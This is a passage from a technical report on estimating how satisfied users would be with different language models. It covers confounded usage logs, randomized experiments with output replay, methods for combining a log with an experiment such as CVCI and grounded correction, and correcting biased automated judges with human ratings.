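- *A3, the same judgment everywhere.* P(Y | x, m, u) is the same in the log, in the experiment and under do(A = a). People with the same trait rate the same answer in the same way.
- *A4, no influence of the trait on the output.* U ⊥ M | X, A. Given the prompt and the model, the output is unrelated to the user's trait.
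- *A5, the same prompts.* The experiment's prompts have the same distribution as the target population's.

The causal graph adds that the model affects the rating only through its output. Theorem 1 then gives

q(x, a) = Σ r\*(x, m) P_replay(m | x, a), summed over outputs m.

In words, we replay model a on the prompt many times, look up the experiment's score for each output, and average the scores. The proof uses the assumptions one at a time.

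1. Among participants with prompt x, the assigned model is unrelated to the trait (A1). Given the model, the output is unrelated to it too (A4). Knowing the output therefore reveals nothing about the reader: P(u | x, m) = P(u | x).
2. An output's score is the average over its readers' traits. By step 1, every output has the same mix of readers, so r\*(x, m) = Σ E[Y | x, m, u] P(u | x), summed over u. This step also needs the model to have no direct effect on the rating.
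3. Now let everyone with prompt x use model a. The output is again unrelated to the trait (A4), and people judge it as they did in the experiment (A3). The average rating is therefore the sum over m of r\*(x, m) P(m | x, do(A = a)).
4. Replay gives the probabilities in that sum (A2), which proves the formula for q(x, a).
5. Averaging q(x, a) over the experiment's prompts gives the average model value E[Y(a)] for the target population (A5).

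A5 covers only the prompts, but Steps 2 and 3 use the same P(u | x), so the participants must also have the same mix of traits as the target population. If 80% of the volunteers were lenient but only half of the population were, the estimates would be 0.72 for A and 0.82 for B instead of 0.60 and 0.70. B would still rank first, but if the volunteers had unusual tastes, the ranking could be wrong.

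### Why the log gives different scores

The formula contains no ratings from the log, so the experiment and replay determine q(x, a) however confounded the log is, and even if there is no log. Jin and Syrgkanis use the log only afterwards, to reduce random error.

It may seem that the log could provide the scores too, since it shows how people rated each output. But readers in the log chose their model, so an output is a clue to who is reading it. The log's average is

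E[Y | x, m] = Σ E[Y | x, m, u] P(u | x, m), summed over u,

where P(u | x, m) now varies from one output to another.

Suppose everyone in the strictness example sends the same prompt and gets either a detailed or a brief answer. Model A writes a detailed answer 25% of the time and model B 75% of the time.

| | Detailed answer | Brief answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, lenient users | 0.95 | 0.75 |
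| Satisfied, strict users | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Average in the experiment, r\* | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Average in the log | 0.69 | 0.61 |

These numbers give the same satisfaction rates as before, for example 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.80 for lenient users of A. With the experiment's scores, the theorem gives the true values:

A: 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.60

B: 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.70

In the log, 65% of the people who read a detailed answer are strict, because most detailed answers come from B. This makes detailed answers look worse than they are and brief ones better. Using the log's scores gives 0.63 for A and 0.67 for B, which shrinks B's lead from 0.10 to 0.04.

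The calculation works this well only because both models write both kinds of answer, so both groups of users read each kind. If the two models could never produce the same text, each text would be read only by users of one model, and the calculation would return the raw averages of 0.72 and 0.58.

### What replay adds to random assignment

For a model in the experiment, random assignment already identifies the value:

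q(x, a) = E[Y | x, a] in the experiment.

The analyst only has to average the ratings from the people assigned to each model. This requires neither replay nor A4, and it works even if the model's name affects the rating. Theorem 1 therefore identifies nothing about these models that the experiment alone couldn't.

Replay mainly adds precision, because ratings of one model's outputs also help to evaluate another model. When someone rates a detailed answer from A, the rating is evidence about B's detailed answers too. Replay also removes the random variation in which answers each model wrote during the experiment. With 200 ratings, the 95% confidence interval for B's lead is the estimate ± about 0.13 if the analyst compares the two groups directly, but only ± about 0.065 if the analyst uses output scores and enough replays. The direct comparison would need four times as many ratings to match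 that.

The same proof covers a model not in the experiment, provided the experiment's models could have written all of its outputs. If a new model C writes detailed answers 90% of the time, its value is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.73, although nobody has rated it. Jin and Syrgkanis state their theorem only for models in the experiment. For C, there is no direct comparison to fall back on if an assumption fails.

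### When every text is different

Real answers come in far more than two kinds. Even if a model had an 80% chance of repeating each token, it would repeat a 200-token answer exactly only about 4 times in 10²⁰. A replayed text will almost never match one that a participant rated, so the analyst can't look up its score. The theorem still holds because identification assumes unlimited data, but in practice a regression has to predict r\*(x, m) from features of the prompt and the text.

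The result then depends on whether those features capture what people care about. Suppose B's detailed answers often contain wrong figures, which the features don't measure. People are satisfied with 90% of A's detailed answers and 70% of B's. Since B writes three quarters of the detailed answers in the experiment, the regression gives every detailed answer a score of 0.75, as before. B again appears to lead by 0.10, but its true lead is 0.025.

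The doubly robust correction from earlier can fix this no matter how poor the regression is, because the experiment's assignment probabilities are known. But it makes the confidence interval almost as wide as the direct comparison's, losing most of the precision that replay added.

### When the model's name affects the rating

Estimating a model's value from its outputs requires assuming that people would rate the same text equally whichever model it came from. Suppose participants see the models' names, and A's famous brand raises satisfaction with any text by 0.10. Both models then have a value of 0.70, which the direct comparison would find. But part of the brand's effect is included in the output score for brief answers, because A writes them more often. Combining the output scores with replayed outputs therefore gives 0.66 for A and 0.74 for B.

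Several experiments suggest that what people believe about an answer's source can change their rating:

- *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) cites a study of a computer game in which players had a better experience if they expected an adaptive AI, even though the AI wasn't adaptive.
- In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025), people tended to prefer AI answers to human ones, but a random half who learned the source had a significantly weaker preference.
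- *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found no such change. Participants rated AI-written relationship advice higher than human advice even when a label wrongly said that a human had written it. However, 31% of them failed a recall check, so many may not have taken in the label.

These studies compare AI with humans, or with expectations about AI, rather than one AI brand with another. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) tested the names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but the raters were language models. They scored answers 8 to 10 percentage points higher for informativeness when the answers were falsely labeled with the rater's own name.

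Hiding the models' names makes the assumption more plausible, but the experiment then estimates how satisfied people would be if they didn't know which model they were using, and most customers do know.

### When the user's trait affects the output

Three common features of chat products break A4:

- *Memory.* An assistant remembers that a user complained about vague answers, so it writes a more detailed one this time.
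- *Personalization.* *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* gives the example of a user who often asks about homework and another who often asks about relationships. The two may receive different replies to the same question.
- *Several turns.* A strict user replies that the first answer is wrong and gets a better one, while a lenient user stops there. The final output then reflects the user's strictness.

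Suppose memory leads B to write detailed answers for all strict users and half of the lenient ones, while A has no memory. B still writes detailed answers 75% of the time, and the true values are still 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B. But strict users now read most of the detailed answers, even in the experiment, so the average score of detailed answers falls to 0.70 and that of brief ones rises to 0.60. The theorem's formula then gives 0.625 for A and 0.675 for B, which puts B's lead at 0.05 instead of 0.10, while the direct comparison is still correct.

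Recording the memory can solve the first two problems, because anything the model reads can count as part of X. Conversations with several turns are harder, because the user's later messages respond to one model's answers. Replaying the conversation with another model would give that model user replies to things it never wrote. An experiment can still compare the models directly if it assigns each person one model for the whole conversation.

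*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* offers a check on replay. If replays of certain prompts contain some feature 30% of the time, about 30% of the answers users originally saw to those prompts should contain it. A mismatch suggests that the model version, the settings or the stored input has changed.

### Keeping the answer that the user didn't see

The same paper proposes the chat design mentioned earlier, in which two models answer, the user sees and rates one answer chosen at random, and the company stores features of the unshown answer.

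Comparing the two models doesn't require the unshown answer, since the average ratings by assigned model are enough. Its purpose is to estimate the effect of a feature, such as detail. Let V be 1 if the shown answer is detailed and 0 if it is brief, and let Vᴺ be the same for the unshown answer. If each answer has an equal chance of being shown, the effect is

E[Y | V = 1, Vᴺ = 0] − E[Y | V = 0, Vᴺ = 1].

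Everyone in this comparison had one detailed and one brief answer prepared, and only chance decided which one they saw. The two groups therefore have the same mix of users on average, even if a hidden trait influenced what the models wrote, so the method is useful where A4 fails.

In the memory example, a detailed answer raises every user's chance of being satisfied by 0.20. Comparing all detailed answers with all brief ones gives only 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, because strict users get more of the detailed ones. Restricting the comparison to people with one answer of each kind gives 0.71 − 0.51 = 0.20. This leaves out people with two detailed or two brief answers, which is necessary because chance didn't affect how much detail they saw.

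This estimate is the effect of detail as these models produce it. If their detailed answers are also more accurate, the estimate includes the benefit of accuracy, so instructing a model to write longer answers may not have the same effect.

The analyst can also use the unshown answer to check whether A4 has failed. Among people who saw a brief answer from A in the memory example, 48% are satisfied if B's unshown answer was detailed and 75% if it was brief. The unshown answer can't have changed the rating, so the gap shows that B's answer depends on the user. Without memory, both figures would be 55%. With real text, the analyst would have to compare people with similar prompts and similar shown answers, since differences in either could also create a gap.

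The paper describes this design for comparing language models but reports no data from it.

### What the experiments cost

Random assignment takes the choice of model away from users, and Jin and Syrgkanis say this disruption is why such experiments stay small. The loss in satisfaction depends on how well users choose for themselves. In the strictness example, 65% of users are satisfied whether they choose a model or are assigned one at random. In the earlier example where everyone has a favourite, 82% are satisfied with their own choice, compared with 70% under random assignment, so an experiment with 400 people would leave about 48 more of them dissatisfied.

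Measuring small differences between models requires much larger experiments. A direct comparison needs about 8,600 ratings to estimate B's lead with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.02. Using output scores in the two-answer example would reduce this to about 2,100, if the assumptions hold. If only 4% of users leave a rating, collecting 8,600 ratings takes about 215,000 conversations, and selective rating could still bias the result.

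Replay uses extra computing time but does not lower users' satisfaction. Generating two answers for every prompt doubles the computation, but a company can generate the unshown answers later, in batches, and for only a sample of prompts. It then has to store the prompts and everything else the model read, which may include private material. It also needs access to the same version of each model. According to *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, providers keep most but not all of their older models available, while a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep it indefinitely.

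## What do learned representations add once an experiment exists?

Random assignment and replay identify a model's value, but an analyst with a few hundred experimental ratings still has to predict how people would rate texts that nobody has rated. A large log can make those predictions more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis use such a log partly to learn a short numerical summary of each prompt and output.

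They use this summary to reduce the number of quantities the experiment has to estimate. They call it a "proxy representation", but it describes the text rather than the user who rates it, so it isn't a proxy in the sense used so far, and it doesn't correct confounding.

### What a shorter description saves and loses

Let z = (x, m) be a prompt and an output, and let φ(z) be the full list of text features. In a simulation by Jin and Syrgkanis, φ(z) has 262,144 entries. A linear rule for predicting ratings needs one weight for each entry, which is too many for 100 ratings to determine. The learned representation ψ(z) has only 20 entries. It comes from other labels in the log, such as pairwise preferences, which help show what features of a text tend to matter.

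Those labels may be confounded, but they affect only which features ψ keeps. The experiment's ratings still determine how much each remaining feature is worth. However, ψ may leave out something people care about. In the earlier example, model B leads because it writes more detailed answers. If ψ records politeness but not detail, and both models are equally polite, every answer gets the same predicted rating, and the models appear equal however large the experiment is.

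Personalization with reward features uses the same approach. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns a shared set of features from many raters, then fits only a few weights for each new user.

There is also a way to use extra measurements without this danger. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, estimate an average from a small random sample of scored outputs and a cheap signal S that is available for all outputs:

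estimate = (average score in the sample) − β × (average S in the sample − average S overall).

The last bracket averages zero because the sample is random, so even a badly biased signal doesn't change what the formula estimates. A good signal makes the estimate less noisy. If the sample contains a share π of all outputs and the signal explains a share R² of the variation in scores, the estimate is as precise as one made without the signal from 1 / (1 − (1 − π)R²) times as many scores. With π = 0.05 and R² = 0.5, that factor is 1.9. But this method estimates averages for groups of prompts, so it doesn't predict which model would answer a particular prompt best.

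### Six ways to combine a log and an experiment

Jin and Syrgkanis compare six methods for predicting the average rating that the experiment's participants would give an output. All six use ridge regression and limit predictions to between 0 and 1. Here f(z) is the prediction from the log alone.

| Method | Predicted rating | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | w·φ(z) + b | Experiment: w and b |
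| Log only | f(z) = w·φ(z) + b | Log: w and b |
| Representation plus experiment | w·ψ(z) + b | Log: ψ. Experiment: w and b |
| Grounded correction | f(z) − α[θ·B(ψ(z)) + c] | Log: f and ψ. Experiment: the correction |
| CVCI | w·φ(z) + b | Log and experiment together: w and b |
| CVCI-Residual | f(z) + w·ψ(z) + b | Log: f and ψ. Log and experiment together: w and b |

Grounded correction adapts the method of Kallus, Puli and Shalit, but it fits the log's error as a function of ψ and subtracts only a share α of the fitted error. B(ψ) is either ψ alone or ψ and the squares of its entries.

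CVCI stands for cross-validated causal inference, which Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*. In the version for language models, it chooses the weights that minimize

(1 − λ) × (mean squared error in the experiment) + λ × (mean squared error in the log) + ridge penalty.

Setting λ = 0 gives the experiment-only method, and λ = 1 gives the log-only method. CVCI-Residual does the same kind of pooling, but uses the shorter representation to predict Y − f(z), the part of the rating that the log's predictor misses.

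In the earlier example, the log's average ratings are 0.69 for detailed answers and 0.61 for brief ones, instead of 0.75 and 0.55. The log-only estimate therefore gives B a lead of 0.04. With unlimited data and no ridge penalty, CVCI with λ = 0.5 predicts 0.72 and 0.58, for a lead of 0.07. A full grounded correction adds 0.06 to the score of detailed answers and subtracts 0.06 from that of brief ones, which restores the true lead of 0.10.

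### How much weight should the log get?

CVCI chooses λ by cross-validation on the experimental data. It splits the data into several parts and sets one aside. For each candidate λ, it combines the log with the other parts and compares the result with the estimate from the part set aside. After repeating this for every part, it keeps the λ with the smallest average squared difference. If the log is badly biased, giving it more weight moves the combined estimate away from the held-out one, which favours a small λ.

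Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a randomized trial of job training, in which the programme raised yearly earnings by about $1,800. Comparing the trainees with people in a general survey suggested that it lowered earnings by about $15,200, and CVCI gave this comparison a weight of almost zero. After adjustment for age, schooling, past earnings and other variables, the estimate was $4 from the survey comparison and about $1,670 from the trial. But CVCI gave the adjusted survey comparison an average weight of 0.8 and produced an estimate of $1,282.

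That large weight doesn't seem to have been justified. In simulated data modelled on this case, where Yang and colleagues knew the true effect, CVCI's typical error was 734, compared with 647 for the experiment alone. With a different survey, CVCI's error was 617, slightly better than the experiment alone.

In their wider simulations, pooling the log with the experiment helped when the log's bias was small relative to the experiment's standard error. When the bias was about 0.8 times that standard error, CVCI's mean squared error was 10% to 35% lower than the experiment's. The two errors were about equal when the bias was 1.2 times the standard error, and CVCI's was 20% to 80% higher when the bias was about twice the standard error.

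For detailed and brief answers, the log's estimate of B's lead is biased by 0.06. An experiment with 40 ratings estimates that lead from output scores with a standard error of about 0.074, so the bias is 0.8 standard errors and pooling the two should help. With 200 ratings, the standard error falls to 0.033 and the bias is 1.8 standard errors, so pooling is likely to hurt. The log is therefore most useful when the experiment is very small, but an experiment that small also gives a poor estimate of the log's bias.

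Two theoretical results limit what any such method can gain. Yang and colleagues show that CVCI's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the experiment, however biased the log is. They also show that no method with this guarantee can shrink its error faster, even when the log is unbiased. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) cites a similar result for confidence intervals. Unless the bias is known in advance to be small, an interval that is valid for every possible bias can be shorter than the experiment's by at most a constant factor.

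A log can replace more experimental data if its bias has a simple structure. In *Predicting with Proxies*, Bastani (2018) studies settings with a large data set on a related outcome, such as clicks on hotels, and a small one on the outcome of interest, such as bookings. (This report calls such proxies surrogates.) In data from the travel site Expedia, clicks and bookings differed mainly in how they responded to price. When the bias involves only a few features, a correction that sets most of its coefficients to zero can need exponentially less data on the outcome of interest. Bastani proves that averaging, weighted pooling and ridge regression can't exploit this structure, and the six methods above all use ridge penalties.

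### When does a correction help?

Let r\* be the true average rating in the experiment and b(z) = f(z) − r\*(z) the log's error. Write ‖g‖² for the mean square of a function g over the experiment's prompts and outputs. Let h be the part of the error that a correction based on ψ can express. Theorem 4 of Jin and Syrgkanis says that subtracting αh changes the mean squared error by

−(2α − α²)‖h‖².

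This is never positive when α is between 0 and 1, so an ideal correction can't make the log's predictions worse. In the example, b is −0.06 for detailed answers and +0.06 for brief ones, so the mean squared error is 0.0036. Applying half the correction removes three quarters of that error, and applying the full correction removes all of it.

In practice, the analyst has only an estimate ĥ from the experiment's noisy ratings. The change in mean squared error is then

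α²‖ĥ‖² − 2α × (average of b(z)ĥ(z)),

which can be positive. If ĥ equals h plus random noise with mean square v, the expected change is α²(‖h‖² + v) − 2α‖h‖². A full correction therefore helps on average only if v is smaller than ‖h‖².

For the two kinds of answer, v is about 0.435/n, so a full correction lowers the mean squared error only with more than about 120 ratings. With 40 ratings, it would triple the error. Applying a quarter of the correction would lower the error by about a quarter, but choosing that share requires knowing the size of the log's bias.

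Theorem 5 covers the case where the log's predictor is itself linear in ψ, with coefficients β_log. A full grounded correction is then the same as choosing the coefficients β that minimize

Σ(Y − β·ψ)² + λ‖β − β_log‖²,

where the sum runs over the experiment and λ now sets the strength of the ridge penalty. Ordinary ridge regression pulls the coefficients towards zero, whereas this version pulls them towards the log's values. Both have the same amount of random noise, so the better one is the one with the better starting point. Grounded correction has the smaller expected error when

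(β\* − β_log)ᵀ M (β\* − β_log) ≤ β\*ᵀ M β\*,

where β\* holds the true coefficients and the matrix M depends on the experiment's data, the penalty and the kind of error the analyst wants to reduce.

With one coefficient, M cancels out, and the log is a better starting point than zero if β_log lies between zero and twice the true value. Detail truly raises satisfaction by 0.20 and the log estimate is 0.08, so the condition holds. If the experiment and the penalty had equal influence, ordinary ridge regression would give 0.10 on average and the grounded version would give 0.14. With stronger confounding, detail might appear to lower satisfaction in the log, and zero would be the better starting point.

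Theorem 2 shows what grounded correction can add to the representation ψ. Suppose ψ measures only length, while the predictor f learned from the log also captures how clear an explanation is. A model based on ψ alone can rank answers only by length. Grounded correction keeps f's information about clarity and uses the experiment to correct any bias related to length. If f is already linear in ψ, the corrected model can't express anything that a model based on ψ alone couldn't.

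Theorem 3 compares the ideal versions of CVCI and CVCI-Residual. The residual version is better when r\* lies closer to f plus some linear function of ψ than to any linear function of φ. Since f is a linear function of φ, apart from being limited to the range 0 to 1, this requires ψ to contain something that no linear function of φ captures. Like the other results for ideal fits, the theorem doesn't show which method is better with 20 or 200 ratings.

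### Choosing the best summary of an article

Jin and Syrgkanis tested the methods on 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarization systems. Sixteen of the systems used one of two Google Gemma 3 models with different prompts, and the other four copied sentences from the article. For each article, an automated judge scored one stored summary from each system on faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness.

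Four simulated types of user gave these criteria different weights, and a simulated choice rule let each type favour some systems over others. No real person chose a system or rated a summary. The simulated logs had 2,000 or 20,000 ratings, and the experiments had 20 or 200 ratings. Combining these sizes with six strengths of confounding and two definitions of the rating gives 48 settings.

Each method then recommended a system for every test article. The table shows how far each method's regret (the average loss from not choosing the best system) exceeded the lowest regret in the same setting, averaged across settings. It also shows the typical error in each method's estimates of the systems' average values, from a separate comparison that used a log of 20,000 ratings and experiments of 100, 200 or 800.

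| Method | Average rank for regret | Excess regret | Error in average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | 2.04 | 4.8% | 0.048 |
| Log only | 2.83 | 7.9% | 0.048 |
| Experiment only | 2.90 | 8.8% | 0.084 |
| Grounded correction | 3.21 | 7.9% | not reported |
| CVCI-Residual | 4.40 | 24.0% | not reported |
| Representation plus experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% | 0.020 |

The representation method is the worst at choosing a system for each article but the best at estimating average values. Part of this difference comes from the size of the experiments. The next table gives the regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the simpler definition of the rating, a weighted average of the four criteria.

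| Logged / experimental ratings | 2,000 / 20 | 2,000 / 200 | 20,000 / 20 | 20,000 / 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Grounded correction | 0.0200 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 |
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Representation plus experiment | 0.0330 | 0.0184 | 0.0365 | 0.0124 |

With 20 experimental ratings, the representation method's regret is two to three times that of CVCI. With 200 ratings and the larger log, its regret is almost as low as CVCI's. Every experiment in the comparison of average values had at least 100 ratings.

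A method can also estimate each model's average score well without being good at choosing a model for each article, and vice versa. Suppose model A's summary of one article deserves a score of 0.9 and model B's deserves 0.5, while for another article the scores are reversed. A method that predicts 0.7 for all four summaries gets both models' averages exactly right but gives no basis for choosing between them on either article. Always using the same model scores 0.2 lower on average than using the better model for each article. A method that predicts every score 0.1 too low gets both averages wrong but still identifies the better model for each article.

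Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) make the general point in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that an error matters for a decision only if it changes which option looks best. A biased model with little random error can therefore lead to better decisions than an unbiased but noisy one. They add that confounding can help if it exaggerates a real advantage.

This fits the results for summaries. The representation explained only 16% of the variation in the summaries' scores on test articles. That may be enough to estimate each system's average score, since errors on different articles partly cancel out, but not to find the best summary of each article. The log-only method can estimate average values poorly and still choose good summaries if its bias affects competing summaries similarly.

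CVCI's lead is less impressive than its rank suggests. For the simpler rating, its regret is the same with 20 experimental ratings as with 200, and close to the log-only method's. Its error in average values also matches the log-only method's to four decimal places at all three experiment sizes. This suggests the tuning gave nearly all the weight to the log. Jin and Syrgkanis tuned λ by holding out whole systems, and an experiment with 20 ratings would include only about 13 of the 20 systems, most of them rated only once.

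The experiment-only method ignores the log, yet its regret with 20 ratings is 0.0170 in one column and 0.0140 in another. Random differences between runs presumably explain this gap, which is larger than most of the gaps between the leading methods. Jin and Syrgkanis averaged 30 runs per setting, but each run tested the recommendations on only about 10 articles.

The results also depended on how the rating was defined. In the second version, users cared almost entirely about their favourite criterion and were satisfied only if the summary scored very highly on it. Average regret rose to 0.038 for experiment only, 0.042 for CVCI, 0.048 for log only and 0.077 for the representation method. The experiment-only method may have had the lowest regret here because the user types now disagreed more about which summaries were good, which makes a log of systems that users chose themselves more misleading.

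### When the representation leaves out what matters

A second test, on coding, shows more directly how the representation can fail. It used real software issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and one stored patch for each pairing of issue and coding agent. Each patch had a score for whether it fixed the issue, based on program tests, and three quality scores for size, locality and focus on the issue. Jin and Syrgkanis again simulated the users and their choices, with 2,000 logged and 100 experimental ratings.

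The study varied how much the rating depended on fixing the issue. The representation came from statistics about the patches, so it described their quality better than their success. The table shows results for the version that adds up the quality scores. A negative gap means the representation method had lower regret than the better of CVCI and log only.

| Weight on fixing the issue | Regret gap | Variation explained by the patch statistics | Variation explained by success alone |
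|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0039 | 34.7% | about 0% |
| 1 | +0.0415 | 8.1% | 96.7% |

The representation helps only when users care mainly about patch quality. Its small lead disappears at a weight of about 0.25, where the reported gap is +0.0003. The paper's grid of winners still lists the representation method at that point. The chart of these results uses 30 runs and the full grid uses 10, which may explain the mismatch.

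Most of the other differences are also too small to show which method is best. In 20 of the grid's 25 settings, the best two methods differed by less than 0.0015. The main exception is the representation method's large loss when success determines the rating.

An analyst can check for this problem before relying on a representation by testing how well it predicts experimental ratings not used to fit it. The test has to use the rating that matters for the decision, because a representation that predicts whether reviewers like a patch's style may be useless for predicting whether the patch works.

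### Which method wins depends on the data

Jin and Syrgkanis also ran a simulation with a known true rating function, comparing the methods at six strengths of confounding for each combination of data sizes. They varied the settings in a similar way for the judged summaries. The table shows the number of settings in which each method had the lowest regret.

| Logged / experimental ratings | Simulated ratings | Judged summaries |
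|---|---|---|
| 2,000 / 20 | CVCI 2, grounded 2, log only 1, CVCI-Residual 1 | Grounded 4, log only 2 |
| 20,000 / 20 | CVCI 6 | Experiment only 4, grounded 2 |
| 2,000 / 100 | CVCI 3, log only 3 | CVCI 3, log only 3 |
| 20,000 / 100 | Experiment only 5, CVCI 1 | CVCI 5, CVCI-Residual 1 |

Learned representations do better as part of a correction. Grounded correction wins eight of the 48 settings, while the representation plus experiment method wins none.

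The simulation and judged-summary grids differ on when an analyst should ignore the log. With 20,000 logged ratings, CVCI does better in the simulation for the smaller experiment, and using only the experiment does better for the larger one. The results are nearly reversed for the judged summaries. Grounded correction's four wins in the first row also seem inconsistent with the earlier regret table, where it did much worse than CVCI at the same data sizes.

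In the simulation with 100 experimental ratings, increasing the log from 2,000 to 20,000 ratings surprisingly made the best log-assisted result worse. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, so its regret is the same for both log sizes. It loses to log-assisted methods with the smaller log but usually beats them all with the larger one. The winning margins are only 0.0012 to 0.0016, so chance may be responsible.

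A method that is best by another measure may not have the lowest regret. For the judged summaries, grounded correction was best at ranking the top systems in all 24 settings, but it had the lowest regret in only six. Jin and Syrgkanis attribute the difference to a few mistakes that caused high regret. They recommend confirming any choice of method with a live randomized trial.

### When the doubly robust step helps

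An analyst estimating average values can use the experiment's ratings to add the doubly robust correction. Whether this helps depends on the number of ratings per system. An experiment with 100 ratings has about five for each of the 20 systems. If individual ratings typically differ from their predictions by 0.15, the correction for each system has a standard error of about 0.067, larger than the log-only method's original error of 0.048. With 800 ratings, the standard error falls to about 0.024.

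The results for summaries broadly follow this pattern:

| Method | No correction, 100 ratings | Corrected, 100 ratings | No correction, 800 ratings | Corrected, 800 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| CVCI | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| Representation plus experiment | 0.023 | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Experiment only | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.060 | 0.080 |

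The correction helps the log-only method most because that method is biased and doesn't otherwise use the experiment. It makes the representation method worse even with 800 ratings, because it adds more noise than it removes bias. Without the correction, the representation method has the smallest error in the table. Its error was already 0.019 with 200 ratings, so more ratings seem unlikely to reduce it much with the same representation.

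In the simulation with known ratings, the correction raised the average error of all four methods. Jin and Syrgkanis then designed a harder case, with strong self-selection, less noisy ratings and a deliberately poor prediction model. In that case, the correction cut the error from 0.074 to 0.035 with 400 experimental ratings, and from 0.066 to 0.015 with 3,200.

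## Does scoring outputs with an automated judge avoid the confounding?

An automated judge is a language model that scores other models' outputs. A company could run models A and B on the same stored prompts and have one judge score every answer. Users don't choose the model, so their hidden traits can't affect which model wrote which answer. Automated scoring is also cheap enough to use on thousands of answers.

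This comparison is free of confounding, but it measures what the judge scores highly rather than what users value. In the earlier replay example, A writes detailed answers 25% of the time and B 75%. A random sample of users would be satisfied with 75% of detailed answers and 55% of brief ones, so the true values are 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B. Suppose the judge gives every detailed answer 0.90 and every brief one 0.40. The average scores are then 0.525 for A and 0.775 for B. This makes B's lead 0.25 instead of 0.10, and a judge that scored brief answers higher than detailed ones would put A first.

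### Why the scores need human ratings

Frauen and colleagues point out that if a judge favours long responses and there are no unbiased human labels, the effect on users isn't identified, and more judge scores only make the biased estimate more precise.

A common repair adds a term for length or detail to a Bradley-Terry model of the judge's choices, then subtracts the estimated term. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can't determine this term. Let each answer have quality θ, let x be 1 if it is detailed and 0 otherwise, and let c be the judge's bias towards detail. The judge's choices depend only on θ + cx, so adding 0.5 to the quality of every detailed answer and subtracting 0.5 from c leaves every predicted choice the same. In practice, the correction relies on assuming that quality and detail are unrelated. In the running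 example, B is better because it writes more detailed answers, so the correction would remove its real advantage.

The paper offers two ways to address this problem. One is to have the judge score the same content written in both a plain and an elaborate form, which shows how much the judge rewards elaboration itself. The other is to check the correction against a few trusted labels.

### Calibrating on ratings of self-chosen models

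*Calibration* means learning which average rating goes with each judge score. An analyst would naturally take the ratings from the log, whose users chose their own models. In the running example, 80% of A's users are lenient and 80% of B's are strict. The table shows the calibration an analyst would learn from each of several groups, and the estimates it gives when applied to the replayed answers.

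| Ratings used | Detailed answer | Brief answer | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of users | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| A's users | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| B's users | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Whole log | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Each model's own users | 0.87 (A), 0.63 (B) | 0.67 (A), 0.43 (B) | 0.72 | 0.58 |

A detailed answer has the same text and judge score in every row, but its calibrated value ranges from 0.63 to 0.87 because the raters differ. Calibrating each model on its own users reproduces the raw averages from the log, in which the wrong model is ahead.

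Calibrating both models on A's users gives the right lead when users differ only in strictness, because strictness lowers the ratings of all answers equally. It doesn't work when users differ in taste. Suppose half of the population likes detail and is satisfied with 95% of detailed answers and 35% of brief ones. The other half likes brevity and is satisfied with 55% of detailed answers and 75% of brief ones. The true values are still 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B. But if 80% of A's users like brevity, calibrating on them gives 0.63 for a detailed answer and 0.67 for a brief one. A then scores 0.66 and B scores 0.64, which reverses their order.

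Hung and Chen describe the same problem for surrogates in general, where people with the same surrogate value can have different traits in the log than in an experiment. Their proxy correction would recover 0.75 for detailed answers and 0.55 for brief ones, using the two valid labels that are each right 80% of the time. In data from the Job Corps training programme, their estimates were close to experimental benchmarks in designs where the standard surrogate method was biased.

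Companies face the same problem with behavioural surrogates such as time spent on a platform. Practitioners interviewed for *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) expected bias because people with more free time are both more active now and more likely to stay. Some still thought a biased surrogate was useful for launch decisions. In the worst case, a change raises short-term engagement but lowers retention, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the surrogate paradox. A chatbot that needs three attempts to answer a question might produce this pattern.

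### Prediction-powered inference

If a company can collect human ratings for a random sample of outputs, *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines them with the judge's scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write the estimate for one model as

V_PPI = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − Sⱼ),

where S is the judge's score and Y the human rating. The first sum covers N outputs with only a judge score, and the second covers n outputs with both. The second term measures the judge's average error and removes it.

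For A, the average judge score is 0.525 and the average rating from a random sample of users is 0.60, so the correction is +0.075. For B, the correction is −0.075. Adding each correction to the average judge score gives estimates of 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B, however biased the judge is.

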